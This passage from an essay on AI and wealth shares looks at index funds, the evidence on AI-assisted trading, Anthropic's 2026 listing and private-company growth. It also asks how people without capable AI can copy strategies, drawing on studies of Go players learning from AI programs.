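In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) uses the Kelly rule to argue that the earlier gains were mostly luck. He assumes that Aschenbrenner's portfolio offered 40 points a year more than cash, with a volatility of 50%. The best *L* is then 1.6, and the fastest growth the fund could expect was 17% in half a year. Returns like 439% would happen less than once in a century. By the same formula, someone who holds four times their own wealth in this portfolio typically loses about a third of their wealth each year relative to cash.

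Brown's numbers are assumptions, and nobody outside the fund knows how good its portfolio was. But the forced sale shows why insight into AI isn't enough. Aschenbrenner could have been right about where AI stocks would be in five years and still have lost most of his investors' money, because his lenders could demand their money sooner. Citadel also borrows heavily, Brown writes, but it spreads the money over thousands of positions, and it learned caution after its two largest funds lost about half their value in 2008.

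Unassisted people made the same mistake. In South Korea, loans for buying shares reached a record 38 trillion won ($26.4 billion) in June 2026, as small savers borrowed to invest in a few chip companies. By early August the Korean market had lost roughly a third of its value. According to Brown, many of these savers faced margin calls in the same week as Aschenbrenner. Index holders without debts also saw their stocks fall, but no lender could force them to sell.

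### How much AI-equipped investors earn

Index holders keep their share of the market no matter how good AI becomes at trading. The losses they avoid by not trading depend on how well AI-equipped investors do, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The best evidence that AI helps investors comes from hedge funds. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to extract information from companies' conference calls, then measured how much of a fund's quarterly trades this information explained beyond the usual financial data. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI in 2022, and close to 60% had in 2024. Funds at the upper quartile of reliance on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds at the lower quartile. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's reading of the calls earned 2.57% in a quarter, compared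 with 0.35% for trades that disagreed.

The gains went to large, older and more active hedge funds, especially those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. Small and young hedge funds had no significant gains, and neither did other kinds of investment companies, although anyone could use the same chatbot. An amateur who asks ChatGPT for stock tips should probably not expect to do better than the small funds. If the amateur's wealth grew by 4% a year and a rival's grew by 7%, the ratio of the amateur's wealth to the rival's would fall to 24% of its starting value after 50 years.

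A gap like that may shrink as more investors get the same tools. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study of 7,896 American hedge funds by Chen, Sialm and Xu. Before 2017, funds that used AI to predict prices earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds. In later years, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that had adopted AI early. Sheng and colleagues did find gains after 2022, but the two studies define AI use differently. Chen, Sialm and Xu count only funds that describe AI as part of their trading strategy, which were 2.7% of hedge funds in 2023. Sheng and colleagues infer AI use from trades, so their AI users include ordinary stock-pickers who have started to use a chatbot.

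*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes an experiment by the accounting professor Ed deHaan and colleagues that shows how large the edge could be for a sole user. They trained an AI on market data from the 1980s and let it adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI added $17.1 million to that, mostly by combining simple facts such as a company's size and trading volume. But this was a simulation in which the AI had no competitors and its trades did not affect prices. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, expects much of the advantage to disappear if every investor uses such a tool.

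Language models are harder to test on past data, because they may have memorized what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked one model how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Tests can also mislead researchers by letting a strategy trade on news before it comes out. When Wang matched headlines with prices by calendar date, a simple rule that buys on good headlines and sells short on bad ones seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. When the rule could act only after each headline came out, it lost 0.07% per trade.

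Wang then ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times through three periods of the American stock market, controlling for such errors. No run showed significant skill. In the median run, 78% of the return came from owning the market as a whole or styles such as growth stocks, which an investor can do without AI. The models' decisions did about as well as random picks from the same sector.

Live tests avoid the problem of memory, and most of the models in them lost money. The Alpha Arena contest gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade American technology stocks for two weeks under four sets of rules. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). In a live test by the University of Hong Kong, returns ranged from a gain of nearly 10% to a loss of 15.1%, and the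 models that traded most did not do best.

Fees make it even harder for AI-equipped investors to profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts for 21 days as AI agents traded volatile cryptocurrencies with their users' real money. Each trade cost 2.3%, and 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. In a second group of AI agents, which traded mostly with pretend money and paid much lower fees, 15% made a profit over a week, compared with 53% of similar human-run accounts.

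Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that an AI trading system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account fell further at its worst point than the index fund did. The system also ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence about the judgement of language models.

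These tests are short, and better models have come out since some of them were run. We can also learn little from them about the private systems of trading firms, which have better data and faster execution. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital, quoted in the Bloomberg article, expects that people whose AI starts to make money will keep quiet about it. The results of Jane Street, a firm that makes thousands of trades within milliseconds, give some idea of what a well-equipped trader can earn. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm had over $40 billion in trading revenue by mid-August, even after losing about $15 billion in July, partly through its stake in Situational Awareness. Some of the revenue came from long-term investments, and most of the rest presumably came from other traders.

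### Who pays for accurate prices?

Index holders benefit from research that they don't do. In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that not everyone can invest this way. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would earn that money back. People would then stop doing research, and prices would become less accurate. So prices can inform people only if they are wrong often enough to reward those who correct them.

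In the betting market, the reward for being better informed shrinks over time. In the first round, the better-informed trader's wealth grows by 0.5% on average. After 100 rounds, the price has risen to about 0.588, the worse-informed trader has only $24 left to lose, and the average gain is down to 0.03%. If finding out the true chance costs the better-informed trader 0.1% of their wealth each round, they will stop paying for it well before then.

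Index holders would keep their share of the market even if individual companies were mispriced. Someone who buys a millionth of everything pays a millionth of the total market value, so overpaying for one company and underpaying for another by the same amount cancel out. They lose to other investors only if the market as a whole is too expensive when they buy or too cheap when they sell. But inaccurate prices can shrink the total, because they lead companies to invest in the wrong things. Huang and You (2026) raise the possibility that AI-driven trading makes prices less informative about the distant future. If it does, index holders would have the same share of a poorer economy.

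So far, AI seems to have made prices more accurate. Sheng and colleagues found that prices became more efficient as hedge funds adopted generative AI, although the gap between informed and uninformed traders grew at first. DeHaan thinks fund managers had missed so much because public information is expensive to process, even when the data are free. If AI lowers that expense, researchers need smaller rewards to keep working, and prices can be more accurate.

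If everyone without capable AI held the whole market, AI-equipped investors could profit only from each other and from people who trade for other reasons. That could be enough, because AI-equipped investors do not all follow the same strategy. Chen, Sialm and Xu found an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of different AI-driven funds, against 0.124 for other funds. This variety might not last, however. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that in standard models of market selection, the most accurate trader ends up with all the wealth. Prices then reflect that trader's mistakes, which other traders' opposite mistakes no longer offset.

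Index holders also have to trade sometimes. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* objects that Sharpe treats the market as unchanging. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, so even a passive investor has to trade regularly to keep owning a slice of everything. Active investors can profit from these trades, and as a group they can be worth their fees. People also buy when they have wages to invest and sell when they need the money. Each time, an AI-equipped trader may be on the other side, and the index holder pays a little towards the research behind the price.

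## What does an ordinary index fund fail to capture?

The index holder in the previous section owned a millionth of every company, bond and building, which no fund offers. An ordinary stock index fund owns only publicly traded companies, and it buys a newly listed company only after an index provider such as FTSE Russell adds it to the index. So the fund often has to trade at times companies choose, and it misses most of the value a company gains before listing.

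### Trading with companies that know more

To keep its fraction of the market, an index fund has to buy when a company issues shares and sell when the company buys them back. Managers usually know better than outsiders what their company is worth, and they tend to issue shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is too low. Index funds therefore tend to buy overpriced shares and sell underpriced ones. This is adverse selection, which means trading at a loss because the other party knows more about what is being sold.

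The economists Marco Sammon and John Shim measured the cost in *Index Rebalancing and Stock Market Composition*. According to a summary of the January 2025 version on the investment site Alpha Architect, they used data from 1981 to 2023 to simulate a fund that tracked the whole American stock market, and varied how often it adjusted its holdings, from every day to once every four years. The fund earned more the less often it traded. Adjusting once a year instead of every quarter added 0.25 percentage points a year, although the benefit varied by decade from −0.02 to 0.51 points. Adjusting every four years earned 0.78 points more than adjusting every month.

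Sammon and Shim also found that the stocks real index funds bought returned about 4% a year less than the stocks they sold. Part of the difference arose because the funds were buying expensive, unprofitable companies, which tend to do badly anyway. After adjusting for this and similar patterns, the difference was 2.8%. Trades that funds made because investors put in or took out money had no such cost, since a fund then buys or sells a little of everything.

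In the 2026 version of their paper, Sammon and Shim estimate that these trades lower an index's return by 0.46 to 0.69 percentage points a year, and that slower trading would save about half a point. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund charges only 0.03%. Investors can't see the larger cost by comparing the fund with its index, because the trades lower the index's return too.

This half-point gap is between index funds and investors who wait, and an index holder's share of the total may hardly change. Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $50, and its managers know they are worth only $40. The company sells 25 million new shares at $50, which raises $1.25 billion and makes it worth $5.25 billion, or $42 a share. A fund that owns 1% buys 250,000 of the new shares and loses $2 million by overpaying $8 for each. But its original million shares are now worth $2 more each, a gain of $2 million.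 The fund comes out even because it partly owns the company it overpaid. An investor who already held 1% and bought nothing gains $2 million at the expense of other buyers.

The fund does lose if the money goes to someone other than the company. If a founder had sold those 25 million shares, the company would have received no cash, and the fund would have paid $10 too much for each of its 250,000 shares with no offsetting gain. The fund also loses if it buys too late, and index funds generally can't get shares at the offer price. In the Rational Reminder podcast episode *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, Sammon said that the average new stock has risen 40% above its offer price by the time Vanguard's total-market fund buys it, a few days after listing. Intermediaries buy the shares to sell them to the fund.

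Sammon also described how a fund can lose when a company leaves the market and returns. A private equity firm buys a listed company because it is cheap, and index funds have to hand over their shares. Five years later the firm lists the company again at a higher valuation, and the funds buy it back.

Traders have also profited by guessing which stocks an index would add. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) reports that in the 1990s, a stock's price rose by an average of 7.4% more than expected when it joined the S&P 500. Over the past decade the effect has been below 1%, and it has declined similarly in other indices. However, Alpha Architect cites research by Hendrix, Liu and Roberts on ten American indices from 2014 to 2023, in which prices moved against the funds by more than 4% in the 20 trading days before a change and reversed by 5.7% in the next month. Some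 of those indices contain small companies, whose prices are easier to move, so both results could be right. This trading probably costs a fund that holds mainly large companies much less than it did in the 1990s.

Anyone can copy the strategy of waiting, with or without AI. Sammon and Shim tested a fund that bought the market in 1980 and never adjusted its holdings. It never owned Apple or Amazon, but its total return was nearly the same as that of a fund that traded often. Sammon told Rational Reminder that waiting would have lowered returns by 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points in 1999, when technology stocks kept rising, and then raised them by 0.4 to 0.8 points a year as those stocks fell. Fund managers rarely try it because they can lose their jobs for straying from the index. Not everyone can wait, because someone has to own the new shares in the meantime.

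### Growth before listing

Even a fund that traded perfectly would own only listed companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can count a company's machines but can't easily judge whether its research will succeed, and the company might destroy the value of its secrets by publishing them. Large investors can pay for an investigation, so they will offer more than small investors, who have to guess. Companies have less reason to go public if the small investors they would reach that way offer less.

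Trammell and Patel expect inequality to give companies another reason to stay private. A company accepts the costs of going public to get access to more capital. The two write that if a few people owned almost everything, few companies would bother to list for "everyone else's nickels".

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is an extreme example of growth before listing. It raised $124 million in an early funding round in May 2021, according to the blogger Dubach. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in early 2025 and at $183 billion that September. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports a later private valuation of $380 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

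Most people who wanted the stock had to wait until it began trading the next day. The first trade was at $111.50, and the price fell to $97.17 by the close, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the stock closed below $83 on 25 November and at $121.04 on 3 December.

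| When someone invested $1,000 | Valuation or share price | Value at the offer price | Value on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $61.5 billion | up to $24,400 | up to $35,600 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | up to $8,200 | up to $12,000 |
| Later private valuation | $380 billion | up to $3,900 | up to $5,800 |
| The offering | $83 a share | $1,000 | $1,460 |
| First trade on the exchange | $111.50 a share | $740 | $1,090 |

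The first three rows are upper limits because they are calculated as if the number of shares stayed the same. A growing company issues new shares to investors and staff, so each old share represents a smaller part of it. If the number of shares rose by a quarter between September 2025 and the offering, the $8,200 would be about $6,600. Even with that dilution, someone who could buy only at listing missed a gain of several hundred per cent in 14 months.

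Looking only at Anthropic exaggerates what outsiders miss, because nobody in 2025 knew it would do this well, and investors in many other young companies lost their money. But wealthy Americans have done well from young companies as a group. By the end of 2022, their investments in early-stage American companies since 2004 were worth $327 billion, almost double what the same money would have been worth in the Nasdaq 100, the S&P 500 or the Russell 2000. If they had invested in the Nasdaq 100 instead, the share of wealth held by the richest 0.5% of Americans would have grown 26% less between 2010 and 2022. Part of the $327 billion was in unsold shares, whose value is uncertain.

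Start-ups are only a small part of the private 19%, which also includes family firms and other companies that may never grow quickly, so it is unclear how much faster private capital grows overall. For each percentage point by which it outgrows listed capital, someone who owns only listed companies falls behind the owners of all corporate capital by about 0.19 points a year. If private companies returned 12% and listed ones 7%, the gap would be 0.95 points. If private firms also remained 19% of the total, with new ones replacing those that list, the investor would keep about 64% of their original share of all corporate capital after 50 years. Unlike the cost of trading too often, this is a loss of share to the owners of private companies, and an index fund that buys a company when it lists pays for all its earlier growth.

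A single unlisted company can grow enough to reduce an index investor's share of total company value. Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) estimated that $105 billion of publicly available Anthropic stock would make up about 0.15% of Vanguard's fund for the whole American market, which implies that the market is worth roughly $70 trillion. Anthropic's valuation rose by $1.3 trillion between September 2025 and the offering, partly because investors put in new money. For someone who owned 1% of every listed American company and no part of Anthropic, that rise would have reduced their share of the combined total by nearly 2%, from about 1% to about 0.98%.

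The loss was smaller in practice because listed companies can own parts of private ones. Trammell and Patel mention Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, so anyone who owned the whole stock market indirectly owned a little of Anthropic. Private companies also borrow from banks, which pool the deposits of millions of small savers, but the savers earn only interest.

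Trammell and Patel make another point that favours index holders. The developers of a new technology have usually earned less from it than the owners of whatever it makes more useful. Railway companies, for example, got only a small part of the growth that railways made possible, and most of the rest went to people who bought and sold goods that trains could now carry cheaply. An index fund already owns many of the businesses that would benefit from AI in this way. But they add that developers still do better than the average firm, and that the infrastructure a technology needs often belongs to companies founded with that technology in mind.

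### When index funds buy a very large company

Companies used to wait months after listing before they could enter important indices. In 2026, FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules to admit very large companies sooner, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). SpaceX listed in June and joined the Russell 1000 about a week later and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month.

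Indexes still differ in how soon they admit a newly listed company. Vanguard expected its total-market fund to buy Anthropic after the fifth day of trading. MSCI admits very large listings after about ten days and the Nasdaq-100 after about 15. The S&P 500 requires 12 months of trading, and a profit both in the latest quarter and in the latest four quarters combined. Ortutay notes that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, so people who own only an S&P 500 fund may have to wait much longer than a year to own a share of it.

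Critics of faster entry say it forces funds to buy at any price. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to geese fattened for foie gras, and cites a JPMorgan estimate that those tracking the Nasdaq-100 would have to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic stock. The bank Berenberg forecasts in Business Standard that index funds could buy over $19 billion across all major indices in the first month. Another forecast puts index funds' purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering.

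Each investor has little at risk, though. Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total-market fund at first. If the stock then lost half its value, the fund would lose less than 0.08%.

Whether faster entry hurts investors also depends on the share price. If Vanguard's total-market fund counted the first day of trading as day one, it would have bought at the close on 25 November for less than the offer price. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will buy around 21 December. If Anthropic shares still cost $121 then, these funds will pay 46% more than investors in the offering did. Waiting may prove expensive this time, although it was usually profitable in Sammon and Shim's data.

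Index funds also gain little from Anthropic's later growth, because index providers weight a company by its float, the shares that the public can trade. At the offering, the float was only about 5% of Anthropic. A family of funds that held 10% of the tradable shares of every company would own close to 10% of most large companies but about 0.5% of Anthropic. Anthropic's founders, staff and early investors would receive most of any further gain.

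As these insiders sell, the float grows and index funds have to buy more. At the offering, Anthropic itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares, so nearly all the money went to a company that the buyers now partly own. Later sales by insiders are riskier for the funds because the money goes to sellers who know more about Anthropic than the funds do, and the funds have to buy whether or not the price is fair. If it is fair, the funds lose only the growth they have already missed.

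### Can small investors buy private companies?

American regulations generally let only wealthy people invest in private companies, though policymakers are considering whether to open these investments to more people. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, so that small savers could together earn what large investors earn. They also suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public, or harder for them to stay private, for example by taxing public and private firms differently.

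Private shares are hard to sell, which is a problem for a fund that buys them for small investors. An ordinary fund promises to return its investors' money at short notice, which it can't do if nobody will buy its holdings that week. The fund can limit withdrawals, but then a family might be unable to get its savings out when it needs them. Or it can list its own shares on an exchange, where investors can sell to each other at any time, but the price of a popular fund may rise far above the value of what it owns. Someone who pays $15 for a share of a fund that holds $10 of private stock gets only twice their money back if the stock triples and the premium disappears.

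Fees can take away much of the advantage of investing in private companies. Suppose a fund charges 2% of its assets each year and a fifth of any remaining profit, as managers of private investments traditionally do. If its companies return 10%, its investors earn 6.4%, less than the 7% they could have earned from a cheap index fund. The companies would have to return 10.75% for the investors to match the index fund. At 15%, the investors would earn 10.4% and come out ahead, but the manager would take more than half of the extra return over the index fund.

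A fund also can't copy a successful investor just by being allowed to buy private shares. The founders of a promising company can often choose among many investors, so a fund open to everyone may get the companies that better-informed investors turned down. Among wealthy Americans who invest in young companies, those with the best returns in one year tend to do well in other years too. This suggests that skill or connections matter, and a fund doesn't gain either by being allowed to invest.

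Trammell and Patel think AI could help by making it easier to value intangible assets and to pool small savings. If an inexpensive AI could judge a company's technology as well as a large investor's experts do, small investors would have less reason to demand a low price, and more companies might list. But the company would still have to reveal its secrets to the AI, and unassisted people would be relying on an AI that belongs to somebody else. Trammell and Patel describe a race between better financial technology and the trend towards private ownership, and they doubt that the gap between the returns of rich and poor will disappear.

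A more pessimistic commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, citing another writer, argues that rapid technological change creates new forms of capital that investors cannot index efficiently, because some people know much more about them than others. The commenter also argues that AIs will have the better information. Index providers took less than a month to add SpaceX, but SpaceX had ordinary shares and had already chosen to list. They would have no obvious way to add an asset that its owners never offer for sale.

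Some people have the opportunity to invest in AI companies but can't bring themselves to take it. Wei Dai, who doubted Christiano's argument because strategies can be hard to understand, has also written about failing to "steal" the strategy of investing in these companies. Dai declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. Dai believed the investment would contribute to existential risk, didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, and worried about becoming biased in its favour. Other investors with similar fears about AI put money into Anthropic and planned to spend the proceeds on AI safety.

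Taylor's proof requires that every player can take the same actions, so it doesn't cover someone who lacks the ability to take an action or refuses to on principle. Index investors face a milder version of Dai's choice. An investor who excludes AI companies because they think the technology is dangerous no longer owns the whole market, and their share of it shrinks if those companies outgrow the rest.

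The table compares these shortfalls for someone who owns a total-market fund. Its first two rows overlap, because Sammon and Shim's estimate includes some of the cost of buying newly listed companies.

| Shortfall | Size in percentage points a year | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading soon after companies issue or buy back shares | 0.46 to 0.69, mostly relative to investors who wait | Yes, but it lowers a holder's share of the total much less than this |
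| Buying new stocks after their price has risen | Unknown; the average new stock is up 40% by the time the fund buys | With each new listing |
| Missing growth while companies are private | About 0.19 for each point by which private capital outgrows listed capital | Every year |
| Missing Anthropic's growth from September 2025 to its offering | About 1.5 for 14 months, less whatever listed companies owned | Once for Anthropic; other companies may repeat it |
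| Owning less of companies with few tradable shares | Unknown | Until insiders sell |
| Paying 2% and a fifth of profits for access to private shares | 3.6 if those shares return 10% | Every year |

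## Which strategies can be copied by watching, and which need the capability itself?

People who buy an index fund copy a result, the market's prices and proportions, without needing to know how anyone arrived at it. Much of what AI-equipped actors do is harder to copy. The difficulty depends on whether the copier wants a result, a fixed procedure or a policy that responds to changing conditions.

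A result is something a rival has already produced, such as a portfolio or a drug. Once a drug's patent expires, any manufacturer can make it from the published formula without repeating the search through thousands of molecules. A fixed procedure is a list of steps that stays the same each time, such as waiting a year before buying newly listed stocks. Under a responsive policy, each step depends on what has just happened, as it does for a good negotiator.

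By watching a policy, a copier can see what it did in past situations, but they need to know what it would do in the next one. The right move depends on a player's circumstances, so Taylor suggests treating an "action" in her game as a way for players to turn their own context into a plan for gaining resources.

Suppose a family hotel watches the prices of a nearby chain that uses AI. If the family matches the chain's price of $140 tonight, it copies only a result, which may be a bad one for a hotel with ten empty rooms when the chain has two. After some weeks the family may notice that the chain cuts prices by 15% whenever more than half its rooms are empty two days ahead. The family can apply that procedure to its own rooms. But if the chain's AI also considers flight bookings, the weather and a concert that has just sold out, the family would have to see thousands of prices, know the circumstances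 behind each, and find a pattern that the chain's own staff may be unable to describe. Wei Dai had this difficulty in mind when he objected that people can't steal a strategy they don't understand.

Understanding a strategy may not be enough either, as with the pensioner who can't read every company filing overnight. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly by searching through a huge number of possible continuations. But the essay adds that detailed enough knowledge can replace skill. A hedge fund with a competitor's source code and data could run the competitor's model without hiring machine learning engineers.

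*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes contests in which entrants could read each other's code. The code was the whole strategy, and it ran the same way for everyone. Half of the entries scored above 0.9 on a measure of similarity to the current leader, where 1 means identical. In only 3.8% of entries were at least half of the lines new.

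### Five tests

Five questions help to predict whether someone without capable AI can copy a strategy.

| Question | Easy to copy | Hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the part that matters? | A drug formula in a patent | A trading firm's private software |
| Does it still work by the time they have copied it? | Holding shares for decades | Reacting to news within milliseconds |
| Does it suit the copier's circumstances? | Reinvesting dividends | Another hotel's prices |
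| Does a slightly wrong copy still work? | A list of separate ways to save money | An airline whose planes, routes and airports depend on each other |
| Does it still pay when many people use it? | Vaccinating cattle | Buying a stock before an index adds it |

A copier needs no special capability to use a strategy that passes all five tests. If the strategy fails the first test, the copier might get the information some other way. If it fails because the copier is too slow or can't adapt it, the copier needs the capability itself or has to hire somebody who has it. A threat can pass all five tests and still be useless to a copier who has more to lose than the person they copied it from.

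Investors can try copying disclosed holdings. In the United States, large investment managers have to publish their stock holdings within 45 days of each quarter's end. A copier sees a purchase between 45 and about 135 days late, or 90 days on average. If the manager's stocks beat the market by 4% over the year after each purchase, and the gain builds steadily, the copier still gets about 3%. If the whole gain comes in the first week, the copier gets none of it.

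In *Copycat Funds*, Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004) simulated funds that bought whatever a sample of expensive American funds disclosed in the 1990s. The copies earned less than the originals before expenses, but about as much after expenses because they didn't have to pay for research. However, disclosures leave out a good deal. Someone who bought the stocks listed by the fund Situational Awareness would not have learned from the list how much the fund had borrowed, or when its lenders might ask for the money back.

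### Strategies with many interlocking parts

Rivkin (2000) shows in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* that a strategy can stay unmatched even when everyone can see it. His mathematical model varies how many elements a strategy has and how strongly they interact, and it leaves out the usual explanations for failed imitation, such as scarce resources.

Twenty yes-or-no choices allow more than a million combinations, and no known method reliably finds the best one quickly as the number of choices grows. Firms can instead change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help. Rivkin finds that when choices interact strongly, such firms soon get stuck with a mediocre combination that any single change would make worse, although a much better one may be several changes away. Small errors greatly hurt firms that try to copy a leader's entire strategy.

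Copying errors do more damage when a strategy needs every element to be right. Suppose someone copying a strategy has an independent 95% chance of getting each of its 20 elements right. If every element contributes separately, they can expect 95% of the benefit. If the strategy works only when all 20 are right, it has a 36% chance of working. With 50 elements, the chance is 8%.

When a strategy's parts interlock, copying it also depends on the copier's own organisation. Balachandran and Clement (2024), in *Partial Imitation of Competitors due to Asymmetries in Internal Interdependencies*, mention Southwest Airlines, whose rivals could all see that it flew one type of plane, used secondary airports and charged extra for frills, but copied different parts.

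Balachandran and Clement studied 13,874 professional matches of the video game DOTA 2, in which five-player teams choose a character for each of five roles. Teams can see their opponents' choices and how the opponents work together, and the draw largely decides whom they face. The researchers measured how closely a team's choice for each role followed the choices of its last 20 opponents, and how often the player in that role acted together with each teammate. When this pattern of joint action differed from the opponents' by one more standard deviation, the opponents' influence on the choice was about 27% weaker. Teams that communicated a lot, or whose players had spent longer together, were better at copying despite such differences. The study measures how much teams copied, but not whether copying helped them win.

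A small firm that watches an AI-equipped competitor probably faces a larger mismatch than two esports teams. The competitor may have built its purchasing, pricing and staffing around software that the small firm doesn't have. For instance, if the small firm copies the competitor's low stock levels but can't forecast demand as well, it could run out of goods.

Meanwhile, the competitor can expand by copying itself. *Reproducing knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) finds that a moderately complex strategy is easier for its owner to repeat elsewhere than for rivals to imitate, provided the owner has better information about it. The owner has little advantage with very simple strategies, which both can copy easily, or with very intricate ones, which both find hard to copy. AI may make even intricate strategies easy for the owner to repeat, because software can be copied exactly however complicated it is.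 A hotel chain, for example, can install its pricing system in its hundredth hotel without anyone understanding how it works.

### When copying pays, and for how many people

Copying can beat original research even when the copies contain errors. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) ran a computer tournament in which each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents. The agents could choose among 100 behaviours with different payoffs that changed over time. In each round, an agent could try an unfamiliar behaviour, observe others, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned a payoff. Trying a new one gave accurate information, while observing others sometimes gave the wrong behaviour or the wrong payoff.

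The winner among 104 entries learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Observation worked well because other agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so they had already filtered out failures for anyone copying them. Good entries also spent few rounds learning, and tended to learn just after payoffs had dropped.

The tournament supports Christiano's hope that people can keep up by copying, but it made copying unusually easy. Agents could perform any behaviour as soon as they had seen it, and a behaviour worked equally well however many agents used it. The winner also relied on others to discover behaviours. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, economic models predict that people who can learn from each other's experiments will experiment too little themselves, although the evidence from laboratory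 studies is mixed.

Most people seem to copy too little, at least in laboratory experiments, and *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found this. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes a 100-question quiz in which 68 of the 225 participants never copied an answer and only 19 copied more than half the time. Yet participants who could see how well others were doing, or how often others had been copied, scored higher the more they copied. Some people without capable AI could therefore improve their position by copying successful neighbours more often.

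Strategies that exploit other people's mistakes stop being profitable once enough people use them. The profit from guessing which stocks an index will add has mostly disappeared, and so has the early lead of AI-driven hedge funds. People who copy such a strategy late may pay its costs and earn nothing. But this does less harm to people who only want to keep their share, because their rivals also stop gaining from the strategy.

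### What people have learned from AI

A responsive policy becomes much easier to copy if people can reduce it to a rule. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to find routes through networks in which each step won or lost points. The best routes began with losses that led to steps worth 400 points. People dislike losses, and in the groups without machines only one participant out of 600 discovered this strategy alone. A learning program, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time people needed for six, also discovered it.

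The researchers arranged participants in chains of five generations, and each generation after the first could watch players from the one before. In 15 of the 30 chains, the first generation included three machines, and later generations had none. Players could see how well each demonstrator had scored but not whether it was human, and 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. In nine of these 15 chains, at least one person in every later generation used the machines' strategy. In the other six, people learned the strategy but then lost it.

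Every network was new, so players couldn't succeed by repeating the moves they had seen. They had to infer the rule, and 30% to 50% of them could put it into words. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better. They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions but have not learned from it how to make them themselves.

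Go is a harder test because no short rule captures good play. Human play is also easy to study, because databases hold every move of past professional games, players can't use AI during a match, and a strong program can grade each move afterwards. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) graded 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

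Memorization alone can't explain the improvement. About 60% of the players' moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves also got better. Moves after the twentieth improved too, and by that point 99% of games differ from every earlier game.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 professional moves from 2015 to 2019 with the best moves a program could find. Before such programs became public, a player's move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's move. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a 30% reduction, and young players improved most.

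That is a large gain for people who had already spent their lives on the game, but 70% of the gap remained. A professional who lost an average of 1.7 percentage points per move would go from an even chance of winning to none in about 30 moves against an opponent who made no such errors.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used 1.3 million moves by Korean players to find when the improvement began. For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study its published games but had no comparable program of their own, and the gap between human and AI play barely shrank. It shrank clearly after October 2017, when a free program called Leela Zero came out. Leela Zero shows candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation of the game. Even then, players improved only in their first 50 moves.

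Players doing military service, who had little access to such programs, did not improve. They also had less time to study and played in at most one tournament a month, so access to AI may not account for the whole difference. The essayist Karlsson doubts that players benefited from seeing the program's reasoning, and suggests that the program may have helped by giving them a vast number of good examples. On either explanation, players learned much more from a program they could consult at will than from a record of what a program had done, which is usually all that unassisted people get when they watch a rival.

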